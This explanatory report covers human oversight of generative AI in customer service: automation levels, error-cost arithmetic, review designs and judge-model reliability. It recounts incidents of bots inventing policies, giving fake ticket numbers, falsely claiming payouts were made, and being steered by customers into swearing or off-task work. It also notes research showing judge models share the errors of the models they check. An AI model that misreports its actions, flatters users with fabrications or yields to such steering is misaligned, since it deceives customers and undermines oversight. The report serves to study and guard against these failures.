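# Human review of generative AI in business: how far to automate and how to raise the stakes gradually

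## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces new text, images or computer code in response to a request. Companies use it to answer customers, write marketing copy and take actions such as issuing refunds. Its output is sometimes wrong, so many companies have an employee check some or all of it. In the strictest form of checking, commonly called human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. Checking costs money and slows replies, so companies want to know how much of it they can drop and what evidence would justify doing so.

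*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey, reports that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function and that 47% are scaling chatbots across the organisation. Agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves, have spread further among large companies. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% report scaling agents, compared with 22% at smaller organisations.

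### Why fluent text can be false

The systems that write to customers run on language models. A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next (a token is a word or part of a word). The software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large collection of human writing. Further training makes its replies more like those people rate as helpful.

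No step in that procedure checks a sentence against the facts. Suppose a customer asks a retailer how long she has to return headphones. If most return policies in the training text give 30 days, the model is likely to answer "30 days". If this retailer allows only 14, the answer is false, but nothing in its grammar or tone shows that.

Researchers call such output a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None produced the correct title or year. A model can easily reproduce the general form of a dissertation title, but it has no rule for working out a particular one. Cleaner training text would help only in part. Using computational learning theory, Kalai and colleagues show that the objectives optimised in training would lead to errors even if the text contained none.

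### What grounding fixes

The usual remedy is grounding, or connecting the model to the company's own documents. Before the model writes, a search program looks through policies, product pages and past answers for passages that resemble the customer's question. It adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, with an instruction to answer from them. Once the prompt contains the retailer's 14-day rule, the model is much more likely to write "14" than "30".

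Grounding supplies facts that were missing from the training text or have changed since. It also lets a company change its answers by editing a document, and lets an employee check a reply against the passage behind it. Several kinds of error remain. The search may return last year's policy, or the policy for another country. The model may receive the right passage and misapply it, such as by extending the 14 days to goods that the next paragraph excludes. If no document covers the case, the system still produces a plausible answer unless its designers have built in a way to decline. To determine whether a customer's parcel arrived, the system needs access to the order records, because a returns policy doesn't contain that information. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues also applies to models that search and retrieve.

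Source passages can also mislead a reviewer. BCG, another consultancy, points out that supporting evidence shows only why an output might be right. In its example, a system marks a permit application as complete because the form and both supporting documents are on file, but one of those documents may itself be incomplete.

### Approval, monitoring and full automation

Say the retailer's system has drafted a reply that promises a customer a $60 refund. Under approval, an employee must accept, edit or reject the draft before the customer receives anything. Under monitoring, the refund goes through unless an employee watching the system intervenes. Engineers often call this "human on the loop". Under full automation, the system sends the reply and pays the refund with no person involved, though the company may keep a log.

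Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the employee does nothing. If 500 cases pile up on a Monday morning, a desk that requires approval falls behind and customers wait. A desk that relies on monitoring keeps up, but sends replies that nobody has read. How much protection monitoring gives then depends on how long employees have to step in. A chat message reaches the customer within seconds and no one can take it back, whereas a refund that the bank processes overnight leaves several hours to cancel it.

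Everyday usage is looser. A manager may say a support desk has a human in the loop because customers can ask for an employee, or because a supervisor reads some of last week's replies. Both practices are useful, but they happen at a different point in the workflow and cannot stop a wrong reply from reaching the customer. Even strict approval determines only who makes the final decision, not how well that person decides, and BCG warns that many organisations rely on human oversight without ever designing it.

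### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

Engineers graded how work was divided between people and computers long before generative AI. In the 1970s, divers were reaching depths that endangered their lives, and no robot could do the work alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how a person could remotely control an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer's help. Their scale of automation became the most widely used of its kind. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they proposed it to counter a popular idea that automation was all or nothing.

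*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job until handing it over to the computer. At level 2 the computer lays out options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, and at level 7 it informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it determines what the person should be told. At level 10 it also determines whether to do the job at all.

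Approval before sending is level 5, and monitoring with time to intervene is level 6. A supervisor who reads replies after they have gone out works at level 7 or 8 and can repair damage but not prevent it.

A single ladder treats a job as one piece. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. The retailer might let its system fetch the order history and check the claim against the returns policy unaided, have an employee decide whether to refund, and then let the system make the payment. "AI handles our refunds" could describe this design or one with no employee involved. The paper also observes that automation changes human work as well as replacing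 it. An employee who used to write replies now reads drafts, which requires a different kind of attention.

Critics have found the levels hard to apply. Tsamados and colleagues write that there is no proper guidance on fitting them to a given setting, and they cite earlier complaints about a lack of empirical validation. Sheridan replies that the original report was never intended to guide design. A more important objection for generative AI is that the levels are based on a fixed division of tasks, while people instruct language models in ordinary words, the range of possible inputs is enormous, and providers keep updating the models. Tsamados and his co-authors conclude that people and machines should exercise control as a team, with less reliance on a human supervisor alone. Their evidence comes largely from defence, aviation and nuclear power, where operators lost track of fast and complex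 systems. Supervision is more likely to work at a support desk than in an air-defence battery, because a reply about headphones is short enough for an employee to read in full.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the most direct successor for generative AI. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and names each of five levels after the user's remaining role. The last column below applies these levels to the invented retailer.

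| Level | User's role | What the user does | A refund claim at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; any action the agent suggests waits for approval | An employee decides the claim and requests a draft reply |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent collects the order history while the employee judges the claim |
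| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | The agent works through the claim and asks how to treat a late return |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays small refunds and requests permission for large ones |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays every refund |

The name "approver" for the user's role at level 4 can mislead, because an employee who must approve every draft is working with an agent at level 1. A level 4 agent acts alone most of the time and asks permission only for particular actions, so its designers must specify which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also note that a level 4 agent carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent when a simple approval is all that separates it from its goal.

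Applying the levels to customer service requires one adjustment. Feng and his co-authors define the user as whoever makes the initial request. At a support desk that is the customer, who has no authority over the company's refunds, so the employee's role is the one that matters for review. A chatbot that responds only when a customer addresses it may look like a level 1 tool from the customer's side while nobody at the company supervises it.

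Other authors have taken up the scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, adopts the five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, presents the scheme alongside two alternatives, one that measures autonomy by the agent's task performance and one that measures it by the agent's role towards the user.

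### Autonomy, exposure and stakes

A company that talks of "giving the AI more responsibility" may be increasing the system's autonomy (what it may do without permission), its exposure (how many customers it reaches), or the stakes (how much harm one error can do).

Autonomy, exposure and stakes can vary separately. A chatbot that answers customers without review has high autonomy, but its exposure is low if it receives only 100 of the retailer's weekly messages. A drafting tool has full exposure if it writes every reply, even though its autonomy is low because an employee approves each one. Stakes depend on the subject of the message and on the tools the system can use. A chatbot without access to the payment system cannot pay a wrong refund, although it can still promise one. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to act that an agent's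 tools provide. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may do little harm even if it runs unsupervised all day.

Capability, or how well the system performs its task, is also a separate concept. Feng and his co-authors stress that a very capable agent can still have low autonomy if its developers require it to consult the user before each action. A better model makes fewer errors, but the company still has to decide what the model may do alone.

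The invented retailer's support desk sends 10,000 replies a week, of which 1,000 concern refunds or account changes and 9,000 answer ordinary questions. In both groups, 3% of the drafts contain a material error, meaning a mistake that could harm the customer or the company, not just a flaw of style. Checking a draft costs $1. Escalation, which means passing a case from the AI system to a person to handle, costs $4. A wrong reply costs $20 on an ordinary question and $200 on a refund or account change.

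| | Ordinary questions | Refunds and account changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a week | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with a material error | 270 | 30 |
| Cost of one wrong reply | $20 | $200 |
| Expected weekly loss with no checking | $5,400 | $6,000 |

The expected loss in the last row is the number of replies multiplied by the error rate and by the cost of an error. Refunds and account changes make up a tenth of the messages but more than half of the $11,400 total expected loss. Greater exposure can offset lower stakes, so 5,000 unchecked replies to ordinary questions carry the same total expected loss as 500 unchecked replies about refunds, $3,000. Autonomy determines how many of the 300 faulty drafts a person has a chance to stop.

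These averages describe a desk whose errors are scattered, but a grounded system can also repeat one error many times. Suppose the retailer shortens its returns period on a Monday, the old document stays in the search index, and 900 customers ask about returns that week. If all 900 receive the old answer, the errors cost $18,000 at $20 each, which is more than the whole desk would lose in an ordinary week without any checking.

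## What goes wrong when AI output reaches customers unchecked?

The retailer with the outdated returns policy is invented, but real companies' customers have also received false answers. In the reported failures, a chatbot made up a policy, claimed an action had been taken when it hadn't, followed a customer's instructions against the company's interest, or gave wrong live data such as prices. A reviewer can spot some of these errors by reading the reply, but can find others only by comparing it with the company's records.

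### Invented policies

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". eWeek quotes the email's explanation that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that no such policy existed and that "Sam" was a bot.

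The news spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said his team was investigating a bug. According to a report from The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the cause was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Cursor refunded the customer and began labelling its AI-written replies.

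The explanation was plausible because software companies do sometimes limit a subscription to one device. But it gave people who work on several machines a reason to leave, and it presented a software fault as a deliberate choice, which could have kept customers from reporting the fault. A reviewer could have caught the error only by knowing Cursor's rules or by looking for the policy and noticing that it was missing.

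### Actions that never happened

Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name so he could be paid. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, reports that he exchanged dozens of messages with Facebook's support bot over several days and pressed to reach a human. The bot replied that it was escalating his case and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had created the ticket only to satisfy him, its answer began "Yeah, kinda" and described the number as fake. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the exchange to April 2026 and adds that the bot could not escalate cases.

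The bot's admission is weak evidence by itself. Fisk Bennett's question suggested the answer, and a language model can produce a false confession that suits the user, just as it can produce a false promise. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not respond to KIRO 7's requests for comment. Still, no human agent had solved the problem by the time KIRO 7 interviewed Fisk Bennett about a month later. It was fixed during the interview.

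A model can make this kind of false report because describing an action and performing it are separate operations. To open a real ticket, the model must produce a command in a set format. The company's software then runs the command, and the ticketing system returns a number. But the model can write "I have opened a ticket" without producing any command. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 that chatbots are built to satisfy users, and that a made-up ticket number is a valid solution if it satisfies them.

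AI errors matter more when they involve money. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* describes the case of Robert Brown, who understood that his home-warranty company had agreed to pay $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. He read in several messages that the "payout has been initiated". When no money came, he phoned the company, and an employee told him that it had been using the AI for about a week and that the AI was giving people wrong information. The company then refused to pay.

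Even an attentive reviewer could approve a reply that falsely reports an action, because "your payout has been initiated" reads the same whether or not it is true. To verify it, someone has to compare the reply with the records in the payment system. Software can make this kind of comparison more cheaply than a person can, for example by blocking any reply with a case number that isn't in the ticketing system.

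### Customers who steer the bot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp contacted the delivery company DPD about a missing parcel. According to TIME, the chatbot told him it could not connect him to a human. He then began experimenting with it. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* describes screenshots in which he asks the bot to "recommend some better delivery firms" and to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The bot wrote a poem about a useless chatbot, swore, and called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". One of his posts drew 800,000 views in 24 hours.

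A language model receives the company's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of text. Developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions, but the training is not fully reliable, and a customer can sometimes override them by rephrasing a request. DPD blamed a system update from the day before and disabled the AI part of its chat, which it said had worked successfully for years. If the update was to blame, those years of success were evidence about an earlier version of the system.

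Beauchamp knew what he was doing and did not rely on the answers, so the damage was to DPD's reputation. Users can also steer a chatbot into making a commitment. The BBC notes that a month earlier, a user had persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar. In March 2026, according to Mitchell, users got the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot to answer programming questions, which could have left the company paying for computation that had nothing to do with its customers. An employee reading any of these replies before they were sent would have seen that they were unsuitable without looking anything up.

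### Wrong live data

Olive, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, gave customers incorrect prices in early 2026. OverSixty, an Australian website, reports that checks found some of Olive's prices, even for common groceries, differed from those on the Woolworths site, while others were correct. Woolworths confirmed it was looking into the problem. OverSixty does not say who ran the checks or how many products they covered, so the error rate cannot be estimated from its report.

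Grounding an AI agent's answers about prices requires a live database. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, explains in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) that a weak connection to that database can lead to outdated prices. When Gal asked Olive, Woolworths' agent, for the price of a product, it checked the stock and explained the pickup fees instead.

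Olive became better known that February for talking about its mother. It told customers who gave their date of birth on the phone that one of its relatives was born in the same year. In a statement included in RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), Woolworths said an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier and that it had removed them. The timing had suggested a malfunctioning new model, because Woolworths had announced in January that it was working with Google to extend Olive's abilities.

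Olive reportedly told a customer that its uncle had been one of the first fuel cells, which supports that account because it reads like a joke a person wrote for a robot. Woolworths' statement does not directly address a second-hand report that Olive claimed to be a real person. But the birthday remarks were probably not hallucinations, and the pricing errors are the better example of a failure in an AI system's data.

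A live connection does not help if the company's own information is wrong. Mitchell reports that in July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer that the price of a subscription would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error. The new price was for 48 rolls, an increase of about 5%. When the customer questioned the email, the company's AI agent confirmed the false price. The company shut the agent down and sent a correction. An employee checking the agent's reply would have needed the actual price list to see the mistake, because the reply matched the original email.

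### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A false answer can also make the company liable. The most often cited example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with a policy that excluded requests made after travel.

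Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee estimated the bereavement fare at $380 (Canadian) each way. There was no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for $794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38, then applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue to update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

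The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved the claim.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Press accounts, including the one from the University of Sydney, often present this as the airline's own wording, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. In Rivers's view, a chatbot is part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for all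 the information on the site, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but did not supply the relevant text.

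Moffatt had claimed $880. The tribunal recalculated the loss with taxes and charges included and ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. It refused to deduct a $200 coupon that the airline had offered, because Moffatt had not accepted it.

The decision does not establish whether the chatbot used generative AI. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about how it worked. The conversation took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot may have retrieved an answer that an employee had written. *Moffatt* is therefore poor evidence about hallucinations, although commentators often cite it as an example of one. Its reasoning applies whether or not a chatbot uses generative AI, because the airline was liable for what it told its customer. A small-claims ruling does not bind courts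 elsewhere, and other laws may impose further duties.

### Invented books in a newspaper

Marketing copy, articles and product descriptions reach many readers at once, without a customer's question to prompt the company to look at them again. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list attributed most of the nonexistent books to well-known living writers. For example, it listed Isabel Allende as the author of a novel called *Tidewater Dreams*.

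The supplement came from King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers. Marco Buscaglia, the freelance writer who compiled the list, told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the result. The *Sun-Times*'s journalists had not reviewed the supplement either, because the newspaper assumed King Features had edited it. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same list.

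Anyone who searched for the titles in a library catalogue would have found the problem in a few minutes. The list passed through several organisations before printing, but none had assigned a named person to confirm that the books existed. A general read-through might not have helped, since every entry had a believable title, a real author and a coherent plot.

### Why automated errors spread

Employees also misquote policies, but an employee's mistake usually reaches only the customers they serve. Suppose 40 people staff the invented retailer's desk and share that week's 900 returns questions equally. If one of them misremembers the returns period, about 22 customers get the wrong answer, at a cost of $450 compared with $18,000 for the bot's error. Colleagues may also notice when one employee's answers differ from theirs, but when a bot handles every case, there are no other answers to compare.

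Statisticians call errors correlated when one error makes others more likely. Correlation leaves the average number of errors unchanged but makes the number in any one week far less predictable. Suppose the retailer's 9,000 ordinary questions fall into 90 topics of 100 questions each. If errors are scattered, each reply has an independent 3% chance of being wrong. If they are grouped, each topic depends on one document, which has a 3% chance of being wrong in a given week and, when it is, makes all 100 replies wrong.

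| | Scattered errors | Errors grouped by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong replies a week | 270 | 270 |
| Standard deviation (typical variation around the average) | 16 | 162 |
| Chance of a week with no errors | Practically zero | 6% |
| Chance of a week with 600 or more errors | Practically zero | 5% |

The standard deviation for scattered errors is √(9,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 16. With grouped errors, the desk in effect draws 90 times instead of 9,000, and each draw counts for 100 replies, so the standard deviation is 100 × √(90 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 162. Compared with scattered errors, grouping multiplies the variance (the standard deviation squared) by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies on a topic and ρ is the correlation between errors on that topic. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the replies are all right or all wrong together.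 Real systems lie somewhere in between. Even a correlation of 0.1 would more than triple the standard deviation, from about 16 to about 53.

When errors are grouped, a week without complaints may only mean that no important document was out of date that week. Grouped errors are also easier to fix than those of forty employees who each misremember something. Correcting one document stops the error in later replies, and a search of the log can identify the customers who received it.

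Customers are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer, because they do not know the company's internal rules and a false policy arrives through the same channel and in the same style as a true one. The tribunal in *Moffatt* found no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. Many errors may therefore never lead to a complaint. A shopper who is wrongly told that her headphones are too old to return may keep them, and the retailer records the case as resolved.

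### How often do these failures happen?

The public cases are not enough to answer that question. Each became known because someone noticed the error, kept a record and found an audience. Cursor's customers were programmers who compared their experiences on technical forums. Fisk Bennett had more than 100,000 subscribers on YouTube, and Beauchamp's screenshots were funny. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, many of the Olive reports first appeared on Reddit. A dull error that costs a customer $20 is much less likely to become public.

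The number of conversations behind each case is also unknown. The invented retailer sends 520,000 replies a year. If one wrong reply goes viral, it could equally be the only error that year or one of the 15,600 that a 3% error rate would produce.

Some recent studies measure error rates, but for general AI assistants rather than companies' own support bots. *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (The News International, 2026) describes a study by the company Product.ai that compared 913 price answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity with the prices stores listed at the time. The assistants gave the correct price in 85% of their answers. Half of the wrong answers were off by $300 or more.

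BeSeenByAI, which sells services that help companies appear in AI answers, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search switched on, what brands cost when their websites showed no price. Across 136 such websites, about 78.5% of the responses still stated a price, compared with 96.7% for a control group of 50 pages with visible prices. A stated price is not necessarily false, since the assistant may have found it on another site, but the small gap suggests that the assistants seldom declined to answer.

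The study also found that different assistants gave different prices for 39.2% of the sites where a comparison was possible, but that number overstates the errors. The researchers checked all 38 conflicts by hand and found that only 16 involved a wrong price for the right company or a price from an unrelated business with the same name. Of the rest, 17 came from comparing different plans or billing periods, four were effectively the same price and one was the researchers' own mistake. The researchers ran the test once, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

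Neither study gives a usable error rate for a support desk. An assistant that searches the open web may draw on review sites and old pages, whereas a company's bot can read the company's own price database. But support bots also face questions about exceptions and individual accounts, which may be harder than looking up a listed price. If the 15% error rate applied to the retailer's ordinary questions, the bot would send 1,350 wrong replies and lose the retailer $27,000 each week, five times the assumed amount.

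Customer satisfaction surveys don't measure how often AI replies are wrong, because a customer may be unhappy with a correct refusal or pleased with a promised refund that will never arrive. A Qualtrics survey of 20,000 people, reported by KIRO 7, found that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. To learn its own error rate, a company has to check a random sample of its AI replies, including those that drew no complaint, against its policies and records.

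## Where in the workflow can a person check the output?

A customer writes to the invented retailer that she sent back a pair of headphones 12 days after they arrived and is still waiting for her $60. The system searches the company's documents for the returns policy, fetches her order and passes both to a language model. The model drafts a reply and a command to pay $60. Software then sends the reply, runs the command and stores a record of both. An employee could step in at several points.

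| Stage of the refund request | What an employee can do |
|---|---|
| The customer has not written yet | Approve the returns policy and the reply templates |
| The system has found the order and the policy | Write the reply, with suggested text alongside |
| The model has drafted a reply | Accept, edit or reject the draft |
| The model has issued a command to pay $60 | Approve or reject the payment |
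| The system cannot finish the case | Take over the conversation |
| The customer asks for a person | Take over the conversation |
| The reply has gone out | Read it as part of a random sample and repair any damage |

A company can combine these designs. They differ in what the employee sees, how long the customer waits and which errors get through.

### Approving documents and templates in advance

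An employee who knows the returns rules can read the policy and approve it before it enters the system's search index. She reviews the text without seeing how it applies to any particular customer. If nobody reviews a revised policy, the old version usually stays in use, and hundreds of customers can be told the wrong returns period. An expiry date on each document would prevent that, although employees would then have to answer questions on the topic until someone approved the new text.

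A stricter version limits the system to approved answers. The model selects one and fills in blanks such as the amount, so it cannot invent a policy, but it can select the wrong answer. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working support system of roughly this type. Its model chooses an entry from a database of answers, asks the customer for more detail or passes the case to a person. If the model chooses an entry, the software takes the reply from it. In a review after launch, the system handled 89.5% of sampled sessions correctly, compared with 79% for the simpler system it replaced.

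The layout of a document may matter too. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewrote Airbnb's support policies as an intent, a context and an action. For the headphones, the intent would be a refund request, the context a return within 14 days that the warehouse has received, and the action a payment to the original card. Together with further training, the format improved the models' results in internal experiments, but Airbnb did not apply the experiments to its products. The format might also help the employee who approves the policy, because a missing condition would leave a visible gap.

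Approval in advance cannot catch a mistake in the customer's order record, or a reply that reports a payment nobody made.

### Suggested text and approved drafts

With suggested text, the employee sees the conversation, the order and one or more possible answers. She writes the reply herself and may copy as much as she likes. With approval before sending, she sees a finished draft, and accepting it sends the reply. In some designs, accepting the draft also pays a refund. The screen should then show the refund amount next to the text, because otherwise she may approve a $600 payment when the draft says $60.

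In both designs, the customer waits if no employee responds. A company can limit the wait by passing overdue drafts to another team. If its software instead sends the customer any draft that has waited ten minutes, employees are no longer approving those drafts but monitoring them after they go out, and this will probably happen most when employees are busiest.

Neither design catches an error that the employee cannot notice, such as a false report of a payment when her screen does not show the payment record. If the search returned last year's policy, the draft will match the passage beside it, so comparing them won't reveal the error. How many of the visible errors reviewers find depends on their workload and the design of the screen.

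*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found 35 American studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their burden had eased. A retailer answering a question about headphones might save more time, because the reply needs less expert judgement.

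The time a check takes largely determines where a company can use approval. Suppose the retailer's $1 check takes two minutes of an employee's time. Checking all 10,000 weekly drafts would then take 333 hours, the work of more than eight full-time employees. Email customers would hardly notice a two-minute delay, but chat customers would because they are used to much faster answers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 support chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, and found that the average reply came after about 15 seconds.

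### Approving actions but not words

The retailer can let the model write freely and require approval only for the payment. OpenAI's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop* explains how this works. The developer marks which tools need approval, such as one that cancels orders. When the model issues a command for one of them, the software pauses the run and adds the command to a list of pending approvals. An employee approves or rejects it, and the run continues from the same point. After a rejection, the software can send the employee's explanation to the model.

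In the guide's sample program, the reviewer sees the names of the agent and the tool, and the details of the command. For the headphones, that might be "refund", an order number and $60. Those details do not show whether the parcel reached the warehouse, so the retailer would have to add the return record to the screen.

If nobody responds, the payment does not happen. The software can save the paused run and resume it days later. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a similar guide from an internet infrastructure company, includes sample programs that send a reminder after four hours and alert a manager after 24 hours. Another sample times out after seven days, at which point the developer can escalate the request or reject it automatically. Another employee may have paid the refund during a long wait, so the software should check the order again before it runs the old command.

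OpenAI's software also has an "always approve" option that lasts for the rest of the run. An employee who selects it for a $60 refund also approves any later refund in that run, whatever the amount.

In this design, nobody checks the text the model generates. That text can include a promise of a refund that the employee then rejects, or the statement "I have refunded you" while the payment is still pending. Using a fixed message, such as "I have sent your request to a colleague", avoids the second error.

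*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against sending every action to a reviewer, because reviewers then start approving them without checking. It recommends pausing only high-risk actions for review, setting a time limit for the reviewer's decision and naming substitutes for absent reviewers.

### Automated checks before the person

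Software can check the draft and the command before an employee does. It can then block a faulty draft, send it back to the model for another attempt or move it to the front of the review queue.

Fixed rules are the simplest of these checks. The retailer can block any refund larger than the original payment, any link to an unfamiliar website and any second refund for the same item. A rule is fast, costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. But it covers only the problems someone thought of, and it cannot easily detect whether a paragraph misstates the returns policy.

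Software can also check the reply against its sources by splitting it into separate claims and looking for a passage or record that supports each one. To support the claim that the customer returned the headphones in time, it needs the delivery date, the return date and the 14-day rule. This check could have caught the device limit that Cursor's bot invented, because no policy would have supported it. A claim that accurately repeats an outdated policy would still pass.

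A third option is a judge model, a language model that grades or filters another model's output. The retailer might ask it whether a draft answers the customer's question, follows the policy and avoids unauthorised promises. In a survey of working AI agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 52% of respondents used models for evaluation and 74% relied on people to verify outputs. Every team interviewed about judge models also used human reviewers. Their judge models scored confidence in each response, and experts received the low-scoring responses and a random share of the rest. This report later discusses whether such scores are reliable.

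All these checks take time. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes checks that must finish before the agent starts from checks that run while it works. Running checks while the agent works shortens the wait, but if one fails, the company may have to discard work the agent has already done.

### Why a judge model may miss the writer's errors

Two language models are often trained on much of the same text. If that text makes the first model likely to write "30 days" for a returns period, the second may rate that answer as equally plausible.

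In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Using another company's model as the judge may therefore help less than expected if both models are good.

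Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, marking the other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had given the same ones. The models answered these exam questions from memory. A judge with the retailer's policy in its prompt should repeat fewer of the writer's factual errors, but it might still misread a clause in the same way.

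Adding judges brings less protection than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula that applied to the retailer's repeated errors gives the same figure: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. Using a different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two types' errors were correlated, with the language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The data could not separate possible causes such as shared training and disagreement among the human raters.

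Suppose the retailer's judge flags 80% of wrong drafts when it does not share the writer's mistake and none when it does. It would flag 240 of the week's 300 wrong drafts if it shared none of the mistakes, but only 160 if it shared a third of them, passing the other 140. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate a judge's accuracy and identify shared mistakes. At a support desk, employees could supply these examples by checking some drafts against the policy and the records without seeing the judge's score.

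### Handling escalated cases only

In this design, the system answers customers by itself and passes a case to an employee when, for example, a document is missing, a check fails or the customer is getting angry. Employees see only the cases passed to them, so they don't see wrong answers that the system gives confidently. The employee takes over the case and finishes it rather than approving a draft. If nobody is free, the customer is left with no one handling the case, so the company needs a staffed queue or a promised reply time.

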